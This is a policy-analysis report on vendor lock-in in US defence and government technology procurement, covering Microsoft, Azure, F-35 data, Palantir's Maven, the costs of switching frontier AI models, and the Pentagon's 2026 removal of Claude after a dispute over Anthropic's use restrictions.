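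The price of that reliability is harder to judge. The estimated cost of the launch programme roughly doubled in a year, from $35bn to $69.6bn in 2013, but the government had also extended the programme by ten years and raised the planned number of rockets from 91 to 150. The estimated cost per rocket rose by about a fifth, from about $385m to $464m. The Congressional Research Service listed unstable demand and a weak industrial base among the causes. With no competing bids for those launches, the Air Force had no direct way to tell how much of the increase came from buying from one company.

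## Case histories from software, cloud services and weapons data

The Army owns its Stingers outright, but most of the software in government offices is licensed for a fixed term from the company that wrote it. The company keeps changing the software and can ask for new terms at renewal. Governments usually get frontier models in much the same way.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In an attack discovered in late 2020, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from several federal agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked its advanced security tools. Those came only with the G5, at a list price nearly 60% higher. ProPublica reported that agencies had resisted the G5 for years, partly because other vendors already sold them some of the same tools.

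After a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft offered agencies the G5 tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them and train staff. The company treated the upgrade as a "100% discount" on existing contracts, so agencies could accept it without inviting other bids. Former Microsoft salespeople said every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. At list prices, an office spending $10m a year on G3 licences would pay almost $6m a year more for the G5.

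The salespeople had expected this, because few agencies would want to undo the installation work. They also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products that the G5 duplicated. An agency that did so would have to buy and install those products again before it could leave Microsoft, which raised the cost of switching.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it was answering an urgent government request, that agencies were free to use other vendors, and that customers kept the tools because they performed well. John Sherman, then the Department's chief information officer, said officials chose the G5 because "we knew it worked". The Department says it tested several vendors' products but declined to name them. Most of ProPublica's eight sources from Microsoft were anonymous, and one who spoke openly now works for a competitor. Their accounts are good evidence of what Microsoft's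 sales teams intended but weaker evidence that agencies couldn't leave, since satisfied customers would also have renewed.

Agencies stayed with Microsoft after another serious intrusion. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through lapses in the company's security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, blamed Microsoft in 2024 for a series of "avoidable errors" and pressed it to overhaul its security culture. But the State Department had spotted the intrusion with the help of detailed activity logs that came with Microsoft's more expensive G5 licence, which gave agencies a reason to buy that licence.

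In May 2024 two senators criticised the Defense Department for increasing its dependence on Microsoft instead of using several vendors. The Department has since made a $9.69bn agreement for Microsoft licences, which officials say will help them track who has which licence and what it costs (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*). The restrictive licences that defence officials described to GAO in 2023 can also cancel out the saving from a cheaper cloud service.

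The government has kept some bargaining power. In September 2025 the General Services Administration announced discounts on Microsoft products for all federal agencies, lasting up to 36 months for some products (GSA, 2025). The deal also included another free trial, of up to a year, for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software.

Setting rules for Microsoft's own conduct has been harder because the Department relies on the company to describe how it runs its services. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention that the company used staff in China to work on sensitive Department systems. Microsoft had repeatedly said that it disclosed the arrangement.

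### The Navy's three-year estimate

In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, wanted to give Microsoft a contract without competition and had to explain why no other company would do. NAVSEA estimated that moving from Microsoft's Azure to another cloud would take at least 36 months and require the government to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", according to its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*. The published copy omits the estimated cost.

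NAVSEA had built its system entirely from Microsoft's tools for running applications, storing data, managing encryption keys and monitoring security. Other cloud companies sell similar tools, but NAVSEA would have had to rework its applications to use them and then get the new system accredited. It also needed to move data between its secret network and a less sensitive one, and had verified only Microsoft's product for the types and volume of data involved. While switching providers, it would have had to pay for both clouds. Federal agencies replacing their mainframes in the 1970s underestimated the expense of running old and new systems at the same time more than any other.

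The 36-month figure is an untested estimate from officials who were arguing against a competition. NAVSEA did ask Amazon, Google and Oracle what they could offer, and all three confirmed they could not support the full requirement "in its current configuration or timeframe". But the current configuration consisted of Microsoft products, so a rival might be unable to meet that requirement even if it could have built an equally good system.

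Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) recounts that G2 Ops, a small business, won a competition in 2021 and provided the service using Azure. When problems arose with that contract, NAVSEA could plan to replace G2 Ops within months but believed that replacing Azure would take years. A government that holds a competition for an integrator may also be choosing a cloud or an AI model without comparing the alternatives.

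The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) placed a $65m order with Microsoft. It also placed a $76m order with Amazon without competition, and the Government Accountability Office rejected G2 Ops's protests against both orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026). G2 Ops sued over the Microsoft order in May 2026. Both companies were to move existing NAVSEA work to the new contract. Having two cloud suppliers doesn't give NAVSEA a second source if neither can readily take over the other's work.

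With no rival bids, NAVSEA planned to compare Microsoft's price with its own estimate and the company's catalogue. It also planned to make future software easier to move between clouds by using containers, which package a program with what it needs to run. That could lower the cost of leaving Microsoft later, but it did not help NAVSEA in 2025.

### Who can repair an F-35

The US military operates more than 800 F-35 fighters but cannot fully maintain them itself, because it did not acquire all the technical data and software it needs. When the programme began over two decades ago, the Pentagon favoured making the winning contractor responsible for an aircraft throughout its life. It hoped Lockheed Martin would innovate more freely with less supervision, according to Host's *Contractor-reliant F-35 model a legacy of Total System Performance Responsibility*. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force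 secretary, said in 2023 that this approach creates "a perpetual monopoly" (Military Times, 2023).

GAO surveyed all 15 F-35 bases for a report published that year. All 14 that answered a question about part numbers had to rely on contractors for them to some extent, and three always had to ask. The numbers were in a Lockheed database that military maintainers could not use. On one deployment, a unit had to bring a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to repair an ejection seat. Maintainers said requests for missing technical data could take 60 days to answer.

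The F-35 has required more than 8 million lines of code, which Lockheed and its subcontractors wrote and still maintain. The military services maintain software on other aircraft and had wanted for more than five years to maintain the F-35's as well, but the programme had not acquired the source code. A ministry that runs an AI model on its own computers without the right to modify it would be in a similar position.

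Lockheed has said that the government has unlimited access to all data for operation, maintenance, installation and training, according to NTD's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About Half the Time*. The law gives the government unlimited rights to such data but excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data", as GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains. Officials told GAO that some maintenance requires this excluded kind of data. So Lockheed could supply everything it thinks the law requires and still leave maintainers without data they need.

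Some of the data belongs to subcontractors. One was reluctant to share its data with the government because it feared Lockheed would obtain it too. Disputes like this delayed plans for military depots to take on certain repairs, in some cases until 2028. In March 2023 the programme was still sending 73% of components back to their manufacturers for repair, although the depots were generally faster.

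Data rights were only part of the reason for the depot delays. Programme officials told GAO that, historically, the main reason was that the services had not funded the work. The fleet's poor readiness can't be attributed to data rights alone either. The share of time that F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), but shortages of spare parts, corrosion and late software all contributed.

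The missing data made it harder for the Pentagon to do repairs itself or hire another company, which probably weakened its bargaining position with Lockheed. Between 2020 and 2023, contractors could earn part of their performance fees for readiness levels below what the services required. Weak bargaining could explain this, but so could a badly designed contract.

GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme work out which data and rights it needed. The programme produced an intellectual property strategy in July 2025. A new plan to improve readiness calls for an extra $13.7bn through fiscal year 2031, but GAO found that it does not resolve the problem of access to technical data. The Navy, by contrast, obtained a full package of technical data for its F/A-18 while negotiating to buy the last batch of aircraft, when it still had a large order to offer. A buyer that waits until production has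 ended has much less bargaining power.

The F-35 is an extreme case of a common problem. The Pentagon surveyed more than 200 weapons programmes already in service, and half of those that responded said gaps in data or rights had hindered competition or in-house maintenance.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video with AI. Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that the military kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The military could manage without Google, but it still needed a company willing to maintain the algorithms.

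Palantir and others built prototypes of a platform to display Maven's results. Palantir's version largely prevailed and became the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map, where a user can select a possible target, compare the aircraft available to strike it, and order the strike.

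Palantir adapted its commercial platform for the military under a competitive research contract awarded in 2020, with a ceiling of $91.2m. The government owns no rights to the code that Palantir developed under that contract, according to Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023). The government keeps all rights to the data it puts into the system, and may use, for government purposes, any training data, AI models and code that it supplied and Palantir modified.

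Toh and Mullins (2026) object in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid to develop a system that Palantir owns and licenses back to the military. This criticism applies mainly to the work done under the contract, because Palantir already owned the underlying platform. The Pentagon normally gets unlimited rights to anything developed entirely at its expense, so if it paid the full cost of Palantir's new code, it accepted unusually poor terms.

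The contract terms the Army described do not mention workflows, the sequences of steps users follow in the system, such as choosing a target and assigning an aircraft to it. The government could own every fact and instruction in a workflow and still have to rebuild it on another company's platform. NAVSEA is in a similar position because it owns its data but has built its applications around Azure.

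By May 2023 the Army considered Palantir the only possible supplier. It bought five months of licences in a $13m order, according to *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023). Officials had spent about two years looking at alternatives and concluded that none met all their requirements, partly because rivals would need dozens or even hundreds of additional connections to military data. They expected a replacement to take several years to develop. Like NAVSEA's estimate, these judgements came from officials justifying a purchase without competition.

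The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480m in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3bn a year later. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO bought its own version in only six months, without competitive bidding, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, up from more than 20,000 in May 2025, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

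Users had good reason to want the system. In one series of Army exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. A product this useful could spread widely without any plan to lock in customers, but the cost of replacing it would still rise as more units trained on it and connected their data.

In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the Maven system become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official said that if Palantir made it the military's main command platform, that "would lock them in for a decade." Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, was more worried that the new status would stifle the innovation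 that had made the system popular.

Palantir says its software can work with many AI models, and the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude did not require it to remove Palantir. The Pentagon has had no comparable public dispute with Palantir over how it may use Maven, so its ability to set rules for the company or penalise it is largely untested. If the Army's estimate is right, the Pentagon could not credibly threaten to leave Palantir for several years.

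### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

A customer can also lose a service because of a dispute with the supplier's government. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

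Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected from its services. These statements are compatible, because one person can lose access while the rest of the institution keeps it. They do not establish how much say Microsoft and the court each had in the decision. Regardless, the court had learned that American sanctions could interrupt its everyday work.

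In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported, and the International Criminal Court confirmed, that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source suite from a company owned by the German government. Unlike the Pentagon with the F-35 or Maven, the court could choose among existing products that did roughly the same job. It was also replacing software for a fairly small staff, which is much easier than rebuilding a cloud system that handles secret data.

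The change reduces the court's exposure to American sanctions on software suppliers, though not to sanctions on its banks or staff. It also makes the court more dependent on a company owned by the German government, although Germany is a member of the court and open-source software can keep running without its original supplier.

### Cheap entry and its exceptions

Of the cases here, the G5 upgrade most closely fits the pattern in which a product is cheap at first, the customer grows dependent on it, and renewal is more expensive. ProPublica later cited it as a warning to agencies considering cheap AI offers. Maven fits part of the pattern, since it grew from a modest research contract into a system used by every combatant command, but the public record does not show that Palantir underpriced its early work or demanded worse terms later.

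The F-35 was never cheap, and NAVSEA became dependent by building with one company's tools, not through a free trial. In both cases, officials made the important decisions years before anyone tried to change supplier, when they chose which rights to buy or how to build a system. A ministry that pays full price for an AI model can become just as dependent if it builds its software around features no other model has.

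A government can avoid lock-in from a single-vendor award if it reverses the award early enough. In October 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud contract called JEDI, worth up to $10bn over ten years. Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, before military offices depended on it. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a successor contract worth up to $9bn.

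The Department of the Navy has since placed orders with all four companies. But each office still has to build its applications on a particular cloud, so having four suppliers to choose from helps most before that work begins. NAVSEA made its 2025 request under this successor contract and still concluded that only Microsoft could do the job.

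## What makes one frontier model hard to replace with another

NAVSEA expected to rebuild its system from the ground up if it changed cloud providers. Replacing an AI model may also be slow. In March 2026, people who used Claude inside the Department estimated that replacing it could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The president had allowed six months. A program can often switch models with a one-line edit, because frontier models all take in text and return text, but the users expected to spend most of the time retraining tools, rebuilding integrations and rechecking systems, rather than buying a new model. They were forecasting the loss of a popular tool, so they may have overestimated the difficulty.

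### Accreditation and integration

Security officials approve a system as it stands, so changing its model can require another review. Capacity reported that systems built around Claude would have to be reworked and recertified. A ministry can shorten the delay when it switches by getting a second model approved before it needs one, or by asking officials to approve an application with any of several models.

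Vetting also reduces the number of possible replacements. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced the ageing Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Many models failed the company's checks on bias, licensing, cost and where data would be stored, so Verint never tested how well they answered questions. The requirements of a classified network would probably rule out more models.

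Integration is costly because the surrounding software depends on the model behaving in a particular way. The software may need a model that can reply in a strict format, handle images as well as text, or accept very long documents. Verint's software needed answers in XML, a format that labels each part of a text. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models could not produce it consistently, so Verint dropped them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until engineers added examples to its instructions.

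Many developers make switching models harder than it has to be. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 5,139 changes to public software projects that appeared to replace models their vendors were retiring. Where file records were available, 94% of the changes required editing the program itself, usually because developers had written the model's name directly into the code. Keeping the name in a settings file would have made most of these a one-line change.

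### Prompts written for one model

A prompt is the text that instructs a model. Developers often reword a prompt many times until a particular model produces the output they want, and an automated workflow may chain together dozens of prompts. By 2024, researchers had found that harmless formatting changes could move models up to eight places in a ranking, as *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) recounts.

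*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4o on other models. All the models are now old. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 92.3% with the unchanged prompt and 97.2% after the researchers' own tool had adapted it. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B rose from 68.7% to 79.9%. The losses from reusing the old prompt are substantial, but a better model can more than make up for them. On harder contest problems, GPT-4o solved 5.5%, while o3 solved 48.6% with GPT-4o's prompt and 56.4% with the adapted one.

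*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports smaller losses when models extracted details from a product catalogue. Adapting a reused prompt raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.5 points out of 100 on five models, using text alone. Experts needed about 60 working days per model to rewrite prompts by hand. An automated method took two days of staff time and did about as well, although its prompts roughly tripled the cost of each request on two Claude models. Task descriptions carried over reliably, but instructions about answer format often needed changing.

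Other tests found little loss on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 1.4% on average when 11 models used prompts optimised for one another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved a model's average score on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. Both papers compared a borrowed prompt with the new model's ordinary starting prompt. Wang and colleagues used a tougher standard, a prompt adapted to the new model, which may explain part of the difference between their results and these.

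Verint's experience suggests that a working system can sometimes keep its old prompt when its model is replaced. Using the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku, plus the formatting examples, Qwen3-32B was about 10 percentage points more accurate than Haiku on Verint's own test questions. Engineers also rewrote the prompt for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automated tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better. However, the test sets were small, and Haiku was an old model, so a newer replacement could lose some accuracy from a mismatched prompt and still outperform it.

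A buyer can make its prompts easier to move to another model by separating the task description from the formatting rules and by keeping examples of good answers that an automated tool can work from. Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs is riskier. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 failed on all five other models.

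### Agents and the software around them

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. The software that gives it instructions, tools and memory is called a harness. Small differences between models can add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without an error about 82% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%.

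Even so, harnesses seem to move between models fairly well. In *MemoHarness* (2026), researchers tuned a harness on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and used it unchanged with six other models. All six did better on a test of command-line tasks than with a basic harness, by an average of 9.8 percentage points. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed on GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.0% to 73.8%.

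*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) also found that its harness produced gains on all five alternative set-ups tested, but the size of the gain depended on how closely each matched the original. Within the same model family, the harness added 7.3 points at the reasoning level its developers had tuned it for, but only 2.3 points at the levels just above and below.

These experiments show that a borrowed harness is better than a basic one. They don't show how much better a harness built for the new model would be, so they can't measure the whole loss from switching. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) comes closer by retuning a harness from a Gemini model for models from two rival vendors. This gave slightly better results than starting again with the same amount of tuning, so an organisation that changes vendor can probably reuse much of its earlier work.

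Adapting prompts may not make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues tested a coding system with four agents, which solved 92.7% of problems with GPT-4o. With Llama in all four roles it solved 87.6%, and adapting the prompts raised that only to 87.8%.

A new model may also follow rules less reliably. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes moving an agent's saved state between three models and measuring how often the agent kept to its instructions under pressure. Compliance differed by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in two of the three pairings. In the baseline tests, Gemma complied 97.1% of the time and GLM 93.8%, so GLM broke the rules about twice as often. A ministry would want to know about a difference like this before giving an agent access to sensitive systems.

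### Fine-tuned versions, test suites and habits

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. The customer can't transfer the result to another vendor's model, so it has to repeat the training. Kim's data suggest how much more work this takes than changing a prompt:

| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
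| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Only 62 of the changes involved fine-tuned models, and most of the projects stayed with the same vendor, so moving to a rival could take more work. Fine-tuning can also tie a model to its harness. *Orchard* (2026) reports that a coding model trained with one harness produced only invalid output with any other, which the paper calls "harness lock-in". A buyer can reduce this risk by owning the training examples and using them with several harnesses.

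An organisation without a test suite, a collection of tasks with known good answers, has to build one before it can judge a replacement model, and average scores are not enough. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points, but performance became reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. The next upgrade lowered the score by 3.9 points, almost entirely because of small formatting errors. A ministry whose software rejects badly formatted answers would have seen the full drop.

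Failures can also go unnoticed. In one project that Kim examined, a dog-breed identification program hid the error after its model was retired and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the changes mentioned any kind of test suite. Having one can also make the next change faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model, but a structured set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks.

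Users' habits are harder to measure. Analysts learn how to phrase a request, which answers to check and which jobs not to give the model. When the model changes, they may keep trusting the new one with work that only the old one did well. Training accounted for about a tenth of the cost in the six changes of computer vendor that GAO audited in 1980. The share could be lower for AI, because people give instructions in ordinary language and an integrator can keep the same screens. Letting staff use two models routinely would reduce it further.

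### The case that switching is easy

Changing models may be routine for most software. Of the changes with file records in Kim's study, 78% involved applications that only sent prompts, and 93% of all the changes only replaced the old model's name. Routing programs such as LiteLLM and OpenRouter give an application a single connection to many vendors' models. Automated tools can adapt prompts in days, and some models are built to work with many harnesses. DeepSeek tested its V4.1 Flash in eight harnesses, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the model's abilities carried over well.

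A customer that stays with one vendor still has to change models when the vendor retires them. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. A ministry that has to replace a retired model has less reason to stay with its vendor, just as federal offices had less reason to stay with IBM when they had to replace its older computers.

Being able to switch models is also valuable because the lead changes often. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the general capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, with Google's Gemini close behind. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

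Most of the projects that Kim studied did not change vendors. Among 2,236 changes that named a new model, 8% moved to a different vendor and another 16% added a second vendor while keeping the first. Projects that reported a breakdown were no more likely to change vendors. Some firms do switch. Verint, for example, moved from Anthropic's model to Qwen and Nova, which together cost less, responded faster and answered at least as well.

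This is weak evidence of lock-in, since developers might stay with a vendor because they like it or because it recommends an obvious successor model. Public code projects may also behave differently from companies, let alone ministries. Still, the figures suggest that developers seldom switch vendors, even when similar interfaces leave them free to do so.

Routing software hasn't made developers much better prepared either. Only 3% of the changes were in projects that already used it, and 70% of those came after the old model had shut down, about the same share as in other projects. These projects also added more lines, 20 compared with 8 for the rest, perhaps because their software was more complex.

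There is a strong case that an office buying models over the internet can switch between them easily. On a classified network, routing software can reach only the models that officials have approved and a cloud provider has installed. Once several models are available there, much of the case for easy switching would apply to ministries too.

### When the replacement is worse

A rival model can be fully compatible with the software and still do the job worse. Researchers often express this gap in ability as a lag, the time since the leading models first had the trailing model's current ability. Because the leading models also keep improving, a model that lags by six months may still be behind six months later.

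Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's current score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The American figure probably matters more to the Department, which is unlikely to put a Chinese model on its classified networks.

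How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the task. In October 2026, Barry reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity and performed like the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch had estimated that the general lag averaged four months, counting from January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

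Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent example of one vendor moving ahead of the others. Anthropic calls it the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own, and initially gave it only to selected organisations so they could fix their software. In its June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them in practice.

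The lead didn't last long. By September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were warning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see both models, but the five-month lead it reports over open-weight models is broadly in line with independent estimates of the lag.

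A five-month lag can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where a defender may have only days to fix a flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, despite trailing the leading models, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Other work may not need the latest capabilities.

Public tests seldom resemble classified work. They tend to use programming problems, exam questions or simulated attacks, whereas an intelligence analyst may need to reconcile conflicting secret reports. Public scores may also overstate the abilities of trailing models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar material.

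### Dependence on integration and dependence on a lead

If a government depends on a vendor because that vendor's model is already integrated into its systems, other models could do the work, but the government hasn't yet connected, tested and approved them. It can fix this itself by keeping a standby model accredited, maintaining its own tests, and owning its prompts and training data. If it depends on the vendor because that vendor's model is better, preparation won't make the alternatives as good. It can only keep access to several developers in case another takes the lead, pay one to catch up on a particular task, or use a weaker model and have people check more of its work.

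In a hypothetical example, a ministry loses access to its model and needs six months to connect a replacement. Each month without a model costs it $30m. The replacement is weaker, which costs the ministry $10m for each month of use until it catches up, ten months after the original was lost. The ministry loses $180m in the first six months and $40m in the next four, or $220m in all. If it had kept the replacement ready, it would have used the weaker model for all ten months and lost $100m. Keeping a replacement ready therefore saves $120m, but the remaining $100m comes from the original vendor's lead, and better integration would not reduce it.

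An open-weight model protects a government against a vendor that withdraws its service, but for now it would usually mean using a model some months behind the frontier. A vendor with a lead can also choose who gets its newest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A government that has prepared well for losing its current service may still have no substitute if the vendor declines to supply its next model.

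A ministry can find out whether it depends on a model's integration or its capability by running a rival model on its own tasks and giving engineers a few weeks to retune it. If the performance gap mostly disappears, the ministry depended on integration. If the gap remains and the rival still makes mistakes that matter, the incumbent probably has a lead on that work. The trial has to take place on the classified network with realistic data, so officials need to approve the rival for testing before anyone knows whether it is good enough.

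## The removal of Claude from US military systems in 2026

At the start of March 2026, the Department began testing which AI models 25 of its "power users" preferred, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Three days earlier, Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and moved to drop Claude, so the Department committed to removing Claude before it had compared the alternatives. The removal that followed is the only observed case of a state giving up a frontier model that its armed forces relied on.

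### How Claude came to be alone on the classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Department added Claude Gov in March 2025. Users on classified networks reached the model through Palantir's software and Amazon's top-secret cloud, Albergotti reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026). Their usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

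The July 2025 agreements with four companies were meant to produce AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Of the four companies' models, only Anthropic's was in classified use in January 2026, and it had got there through Palantir before the July agreements. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still limited to unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

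Michael gave a commercial explanation for this in the interview that Ma reported. He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the Department while its competitors had been slower to pursue large customers and to send engineers to work alongside them. Quality was also a factor, as federal officials widely considered Anthropic's models more capable than rival products, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times.

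The military used Claude mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than a human analyst could, a person familiar with the work told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was also deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows were created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so replacing the model would mean reworking parts of the software around it.

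### The quarrel over the terms of use

In autumn 2025 the Department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil as well, and told Anthropic that it would first have to remove every use restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

In early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei told Michael to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael later gave the court an account similar to the administration's, saying Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call in real time to ask for an exception.

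The two sides disagreed about how use restrictions work in practice. Officials argued that the banned categories had wide grey areas and that the military could not negotiate individual cases with a company. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one told Albergotti. Anthropic replied that its two limits had never interfered with an actual operation.

Hegseth settled the Department's position on 9 January 2026 with his "any lawful use" memo. That month US forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid in which they captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

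A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the operation, in a way that implied the company might disapprove because people had been shot. Palantir alerted the Pentagon. Michael said he was alarmed that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next such operation, and took his concern to Hegseth.

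Anthropic denied expressing any such concern. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department, or with its partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Before the government acted against the company, Amodei confirmed to the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question. The accounts therefore differ mainly over the tone and purpose of a conversation between two companies, and no transcript of it is public. The conversation alarmed officials because they had no other model to turn to.

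By February officials were openly discussing a break with Anthropic. One told Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain" and that the Department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing its hand (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*). An administration official conceded that other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said none of the Department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. A defence official had been more frank before the meeting, telling Axios that "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*). Hegseth gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

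Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Exclusion would also leave the Department without its only classified model. Compulsion might fail in court. One defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could argue that the Act did not cover software already custom-built for sensitive government work. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to choose compulsion, but it chose exclusion.

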